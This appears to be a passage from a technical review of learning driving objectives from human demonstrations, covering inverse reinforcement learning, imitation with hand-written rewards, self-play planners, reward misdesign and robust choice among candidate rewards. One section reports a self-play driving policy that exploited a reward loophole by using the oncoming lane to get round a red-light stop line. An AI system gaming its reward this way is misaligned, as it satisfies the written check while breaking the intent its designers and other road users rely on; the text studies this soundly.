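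Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, express perceived risk as a formula. In their model, the driver estimates how likely the car is to be at each point ahead. The model multiplies this probability by the consequence of hitting whatever is there and adds up the results to get the perceived risk, which a controller keeps below a threshold. The model's predictions agreed with published findings on human driving in seven kinds of situation, including bends, narrow lanes, overtaking and oncoming traffic. This is an impressive range for a single principle, but other principles might predict the same typical behaviour.

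Methods that assume a weighted sum of features would be a poor fit for a driver who keeps risk below a threshold. Under a weighted sum, a driver in enough of a hurry will accept any amount of extra risk. A driver with a threshold won't exceed it to save time, and small changes in risk below it have no effect on the driving. An algorithm fitted to this driver's calm motorway trips could therefore give risk a weight near zero, which would suggest that the driver hardly cares about it.

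A driver who leaves a long gap to the car ahead may be doing so to save mental effort rather than for safety. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* points out that following closely demands constant attention, while a longer gap lets the driver relax.

In the loaded van, which has twice the stopping distance, a driver who keeps a habitual two-second gap would still keep it, while one who regulates perceived risk would drop back if they realised how poorly the van brakes. Recordings of the same person driving both the car and the van could therefore help decide between these theories, which recordings from one car cannot do.

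### Rewards fitted to real drivers

Most researchers who fit rewards to human driving choose a list of features and estimate a weight for each. The choice of features can matter as much as the weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) studied pairs of people driving small personal vehicles side by side. At each recorded moment, the model compared possible movements over the next three seconds. The fitted weights maximized the probability of the movements closest to what the drivers did.

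The average log-likelihood of the movement the driver chose was −4.774 for a random choice, −3.786 with equal weights and −3.346 with fitted weights. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.8%, 2.3% and 3.5%. Equal weights therefore achieved 69% of the fitted weights' improvement in log-likelihood over chance, even though the data had not influenced how much each feature counted.

The researchers also refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and testing on that pair. This is a good test of whether preferences carry over to other people. But the drivers were almost always cruising, so the data didn't show how much they minded standing still. The fit also treated each moment separately, so it missed effects that build up over a journey, such as the vehicles swapping sides. Several of the planner's final weights differed from the fitted ones.

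Omitting a feature from a cost function can distort the weights estimated for the others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) fitted cost functions to NGSIM, the highway data set that the Stanford group also used for GAIL. Adding a feature for courtesy to other drivers made the cost function better at reproducing human driving. Without that feature, a driver who slows down to let someone in might appear to prefer long gaps or low speeds.

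Drivers also differ from one another. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits separate rewards to individual drivers and uses them to explain decisions such as lane changes. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that no single cost function can represent a varied group, so they estimate a distribution of cost functions. People in their user study recognised the driving styles that the method had extracted. This is useful evidence because it is independent of the model fit, but someone who recognises an aggressive style may still not know whether the driver is in a hurry or unaware of the danger.

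*HAD-Gen* (2025) shows how easily a fitted weight can mislead. It grouped drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious by how much of their driving was high-risk, then fitted a reward to each group. The weights differed significantly between groups, as expected given that the drivers had been sorted by risk. For aggressive drivers, time headway had the most negative weight. Taken literally, this means that they enjoy being close to the car in front, so a vehicle trained on that reward would tailgate even when it had no need to hurry. More probably, they wanted to go faster and tolerated the short gap.

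A safety weight that stays the same from place to place would be better evidence of a real objective. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) reports overall safety weights of 0.9984 and 0.9989 in two settings at intersections without traffic lights. Training started both weights at 1, so they may be this close only because the data had too little information to move them. Training again with one of them started at 5 would be a simple check.

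The same model gives each driver a weight, which was lower on fast trajectories and higher on slow ones. The researchers interpret this weight as sensitivity to safety, but it could equally reflect traffic, since the same person drives fast through an empty junction and slowly through a busy one.

Rawat and Rust describe a much larger example, a route-choice reward with 360 million parameters that Google fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. That many trips cover ordinary route preferences well, but a driver's preference for a quieter road reveals little about how they would handle an emergency on it.

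Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of route and activity choice and explain what different tests of them can show. Testing a model on unseen trips shows how well it predicts the same population on the same network. Testing it on a different network shows whether it transfers. Checking whether it has recovered people's preferences requires an actual intervention, such as closing a road, or artificial data with known preferences. They find that evidence on interventions and transfer between networks is still limited. The same distinction also applies to a weight on following distance in a driver's objective, where changing the brakes would be a suitable intervention.

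### Driving one way and wanting another

A perfectly recovered driving objective could still be the wrong one for the driver's automated car. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course, and in a later session rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Nobody told the students that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make that style harder to recognise.

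Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. On average, the drivers preferred significantly more defensive driving than they had demonstrated. They also tended to prefer the style they *believed* was theirs, with a correlation of 0.86 between the defensiveness of their preferred and believed styles. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style, depending on the situation, and the correlation between their believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40.

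The evidence is modest. Most participants were aged 18 to 24, and the simulator didn't move, which can make speed hard to judge. The main statistical test compared about 60 choices from only 15 people, so the result may be less certain than it appears. The preference was significant in only two of the four situations, and in a lane change around a slowing car, the average preferred style was slightly more aggressive than the participants' own. One participant complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

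The result also doesn't show that the students had driven against their own wishes. A driver knows what the car is about to do and can correct it, so the same person may reasonably accept a short gap when driving and dislike it as a passenger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control.

The difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven hardly matters for simulated traffic, which should reproduce what drivers actually do, but it matters a great deal when building a car to carry them. A student might keep a one-second gap while driving, believe it was two seconds, and want two seconds as a passenger. The recording would accurately show the one-second gap, which is the wrong target for the car. More laps of the course would only measure that gap more precisely.

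## Supplying what demonstrations leave out

If engineers cannot infer a driver's concern for safety from recordings, they can specify part of it by hand and use imitation to learn the rest. They can also train without demonstrations, look for other kinds of evidence, or choose behaviour that would be tolerable whatever the driver cared about.

### Imitation plus a penalty for danger

Using Waymo's San Francisco fleet data, Lu and colleagues trained a policy to maximise

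E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E_E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward R, the second is behavioural cloning, and λ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy in familiar traffic, but in a state that no demonstrator entered, cloning offers little guidance and the policy depends mostly on the reward.

The reward has two parts. The first is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it is zero beyond one metre and −1 at contact. The second starts to fall one metre inside the edge of the road and reaches −2 one metre outside it. Neither part covers speed, lanes, traffic lights or progress.

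Lu and colleagues had 6.4 million ten-second training segments. They ranked a separate 4 million by difficulty, using Bronstein and colleagues' classifier. Every method did best when trained on the hardest tenth. The table gives the results of that training. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, hardest 10% (%) | Failures, all segments (%) | Distance compared with demonstrator, all segments (%) |
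|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88 |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the spreads between training runs overlap. The combined policy covered only 88% of the demonstrators' distance. A car that covers less road has fewer chances to hit something, so slower driving may explain part of the gain. Adding a small reward for progress made the car go significantly further with no major loss of safety.

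The reward also changed the mix of failures, reducing the kinds it described while others took up a larger share. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by type. MGAIL clipped something in passing 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 times for the combined policy. But the combined policy had 7 collisions after moving wrongly into another lane, and MGAIL had none. In another 15 cases, the combined policy's car strayed from the recorded path and a simulated car hit it as a result. This happened 6 times with MGAIL.

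### Driving without demonstrations

A written reward might even replace the demonstrations. In *self-play*, a policy learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained one this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a system called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy was rewarded for reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver had its own random weights on these rewards and penalties, so the policy had to cope with cautious drivers and a few who drove against the flow of traffic.

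The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. In a separate test on scenes recorded by Waymo, with the other cars controlled by a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

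DriveRL, the teacher in Wang's DriveZero system, also starts from random weights but mostly trains among replayed and IDM cars. Its reward combines penalties for serious events, a bonus for reaching the goal, and the product of six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, a comfortable ride can't make up for a safety score near zero.

The next table shows scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the hard scenarios of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. It compares DriveRL with planners that learned from human drivers. Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, while PlannerRFT and Plan-R1 refined imitation with reinforcement learning.

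| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human, replayed | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| PlannerRFT | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Plan-R1 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DriveRL | 90.0 | 89.2 |

The refined planners did slightly better than Diffusion Planner in replayed traffic and 3 to 8 points better in reacting traffic. DriveRL's lead is much larger, but the score measures progress, safety, compliance and comfort, and DriveRL's reward covers largely the same things. The human's low score in reacting traffic is also misleading, because the human's driving is a recording that doesn't change when other cars behave differently.

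A similar caution applies to DriveZero's result on NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that use camera images. Its best version scored 95.3 and the human driver 94.8. The human scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and keeping a safe time to collision, while DriveZero scored 99.2 and 97.3. DriveZero scored higher overall because it made more progress, 92.5 against 87.5. Wang's team at Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic, but gives no safety figures.

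In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train a planner that works from images. A teacher that knows every car's exact position labels the states the planner reaches, as the human did in DAgger. In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, the planner's average driving score was 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human trajectories. DriveZero later reached 46.6. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the planner trained on human trajectories scored 32.5, compared with 27.6 for DriveZero and 21.6 for Rowe and colleagues' planner.

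Human trajectories are still good training targets. When Wang's team trained the camera planner on them, it scored 93.9 on NAVSIM, against 93.6 with DriveRL's trajectories. The planner scored higher with DriveRL's trajectories, at 94.4, only when the team added ones for routes that nobody had driven in the recorded scenes.

### What half an hour of human driving adds

A reward for arriving without a crash doesn't settle how drivers should share the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to fill that gap. Their reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first clone a policy τ from a small set of recordings, then add a penalty to the self-play loss:

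λ E_π[ KL( τ(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ) ]

The KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities. It is averaged over states that the self-play policy reaches, so the clone constrains that policy even in states that don't appear in the recordings.

Adding 30 minutes of human recordings reduced the self-play policy's at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6%. But with the recordings, the self-play policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, so its overall success rate hardly changed (96.7% without human data and 96.8% with it).

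The change in driving behavior is clearer. Policies trained with human data kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded at intersections. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for policies trained without it. Their at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for policies trained without human data.

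Half an hour of driving would almost never include a crash, so the policy can't have learned from the recordings how bad a crash is. It probably learned a human pace and some conventions. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, which encourages a policy trained without human data to rush. A hand-written speed penalty might therefore bring some of the same benefit, and comparing the two would show how much of the benefit depends on human data.

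Researchers disagree about whether to use such an anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie self-play to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore, and *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without an anchor. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained only to maximise a reward may be unpredictable to people, and it anchors its own policies to a large imitation model. Cornelisse and colleagues' results favour an anchor for driving among people, but their tests used recordings of people, who could not respond.

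### When the written reward is wrong

All these systems depend on hand-written rewards, which are easy to get wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 rewarded rules of thumb, such as staying near the lane centre, instead of outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

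Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for such flaws. One is to find the point at which taking a risk and avoiding it have the same expected reward. In Cornelisse and colleagues' reward, staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 1 and crashing earns −1. If we ignore discounting and assume that a crash ends the trip, setting off has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%. Under Lu and colleagues' reward, two steps spent half a metre from a parked car carry the same penalty as one step in contact with it, at any speed.

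The trained policies crash far less often than these reward weights would allow, because their scenarios seldom force a choice between arriving and staying safe. A reward that weights arrival and safety badly can still produce good driving until a scenario forces that choice.

A reward can also have loopholes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies much like Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in the driving simulator CARLA, the car had used the oncoming lane to get round the line. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

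Lu and colleagues reply to Knox and colleagues that imitation can guide most of the driving, so the reward only has to encode basic safety. Sisask and colleagues suggest a similar division. They would repair the traffic-light penalty by hand but might learn yielding from human data, because they could not find a general way to determine whether a car had yielded. This answer is good for ordinary traffic but weaker in emergencies, where recordings are lacking and the policy depends mainly on the written reward.

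### More drivers and more roads

Researchers can collect evidence that rules out more candidate rewards instead of writing the reward themselves. Kim and colleagues assume a limit on each demonstrator's mistakes, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that no driver has to be nearly perfect, provided that each seriously wrong reward would mean that at least one driver had exceeded their limit.

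Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many drivers are observed. A constant reward makes every driver's behavior optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. If all the drivers use the same roads, their demonstrations also can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

Changing the dynamics can remove the shaping, as in the earlier ice example. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that, under fixed dynamics, all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy driver differ only by shaping. If researchers record the same driver in two environments, one reward has to fit both policies. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the potentials that each environment leaves undetermined. The reward is identified up to a constant if only constant functions satisfy

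Φ₁(s) − γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γE₂[Φ₂(s′)]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment.

Take the earlier car that is either at a safe distance or close behind another. On a dry road, braking always restores the gap, while in rain it fails with probability p. Staying back, approaching and holding work as before, which forces Φ₁ and Φ₂ to be the same function Φ. The equation for braking then becomes

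γp ( Φ(close) − Φ(safe) ) = 0

Even the lightest rain removes the ambiguity in theory, but the analyst has to divide by γp, where p is the chance that braking fails, and a small p greatly magnifies errors. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the comparison between dry and wet driving is off by 0.1. The estimate of Φ(close) − Φ(safe) is then off by 0.22 if braking fails half the time, and by 11 if it fails one time in a hundred. An error of 11 is enough to hide the shaping that made the car approach and brake forever on ice. A second environment therefore helps most when the driver's usual actions have very different effects there.

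Assumptions can also narrow the set of rewards that fit a driver's behavior. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, and give an efficient algorithm for finding one that fits the behavior while changing as few times as possible. This helps if the driver's priorities are stable.

### What drivers never do

*Constraint inference* assumes that drivers have an ordinary aim, such as arriving quickly, and looks for prohibitions that would explain why they passed up options that served it better. An action that drivers never take is evidence of a prohibition only if they had a reason to take it.

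Suppose using an empty bus lane is worth 2 units more than staying in a queue. Under the maximum-entropy rule, a driver who felt free to use the lane would do so 88% of the time. The chance that such a driver would stay in the queue on ten independent trips is below one in a billion, so if the record shows this, the analyst has probably left out a rule or a penalty. Now suppose driving on the pavement is normally 10 units worse than staying on the road. Even a driver who felt free to do it would have a 96% chance of never doing it on 1,000 occasions. Its absence from the record is therefore almost no evidence that the driver considers it forbidden, and in an emergency an empty pavement may be the best place to steer.

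A car can also appear to follow a rule that has no effect on it. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenarios in which two cars would collide if neither changed speed, with a stop line in front of one of them. There were no collisions, and in 41% of cases the car behind the stop line gave way, as a rule about stop lines would require. But when the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scenario, which recordings alone would not have revealed.

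### Asking people

People can judge simulated scenes that nobody has driven. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every kind of feedback as a restriction on the possible rewards. If someone prefers one clip to another, this excludes every reward that gives the second clip a higher total. A common model goes further and links the strength of the preference to the totals G₁ and G₂:

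P(prefer clip 1) = exp G₁ / (exp G₁ + exp G₂)

A 99% preference for hard braking over a crash would mean a difference of 4.6 units. Almost everyone would choose braking, so distinguishing 99% from 99.9% would take many replies. Harder choices, such as between a certain crash at 20 km/h and a small chance of one at 60 km/h, are more informative. Recordings of careful drivers contain few choices like this.

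Comparisons can also expose shaping if the clips end in different states. In the ice example, the true reward gives 0 for both a one-step clip of staying back and a one-step clip of approaching. The shaped reward gives 0 for staying back and −9 for approaching, so the two rewards predict different answers. But this works only if viewers judge each clip by itself. If they also consider what the driver will do next on a dry road, approaching is worth −0.9 under both rewards, and the answers no longer distinguish them.

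When a person takes over from an automated car, the correction compares what the car was about to do with what the person did instead. It covers situations that the car's own driving leads to, which may be missing from recordings of human driving. Direct questions can determine the size of a reward as well as its direction. Lazzati and Metelli's framework accepts answers such as "this action is worth 80% of that whole trip", which, like an anchor action, help only if they are correct.

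All these methods can be used to ask passengers how they want to be driven, which recordings of their own driving may not show. But people also make mistakes in their answers, like the students who failed to recognise their own driving style.

### Acting without knowing the reward

Even after all this feedback, many rewards may still fit. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the policy x that achieves

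min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Here r ranges over every reward consistent with the feedback. When the aim is to plan a drive, L(r, x) is how far the policy x falls short of the best policy under r.

Suppose a car has learned from the driver who slows down outside a school, and now reaches a school without a speed camera. The recordings allow a reward for protecting children and one for avoiding fines. With made-up losses, the choice might look like this:

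| Speed | Loss if the driver cared about children | Loss if the driver cared about fines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 | 2 |
| 40 km/h | 5 | 1 |
| 50 km/h | 12 | 0 |

An engineer who picked the second reward would let the car drive at 50 km/h and risk a loss of 12. The robust choice is 30 km/h, where the loss is at most 2. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback. If it is too large for the intended use, no choice is safe enough, and the engineer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

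Many imitation algorithms already train a policy against a worst-case cost. GAIL, for example, uses the worst cost that its discriminator can find. But it measures the loss in the training environment, so the policy's robustness doesn't automatically extend to a new road or a heavier vehicle.

The method gives every remaining reward full weight, however implausible. Suppose someone adds a third reward, for a driver worried about being hit from behind, with losses of 9, 3 and 0 at the three speeds. The robust choice becomes 40 km/h, which isn't the best speed under any of the three rewards. If the set also includes Armstrong and Mindermann's driver who wants to crash, guarding against the worst case can rule out sensible driving. Someone still has to decide which rewards are too implausible to count, which takes the same kind of judgement about safety as writing a reward by hand.
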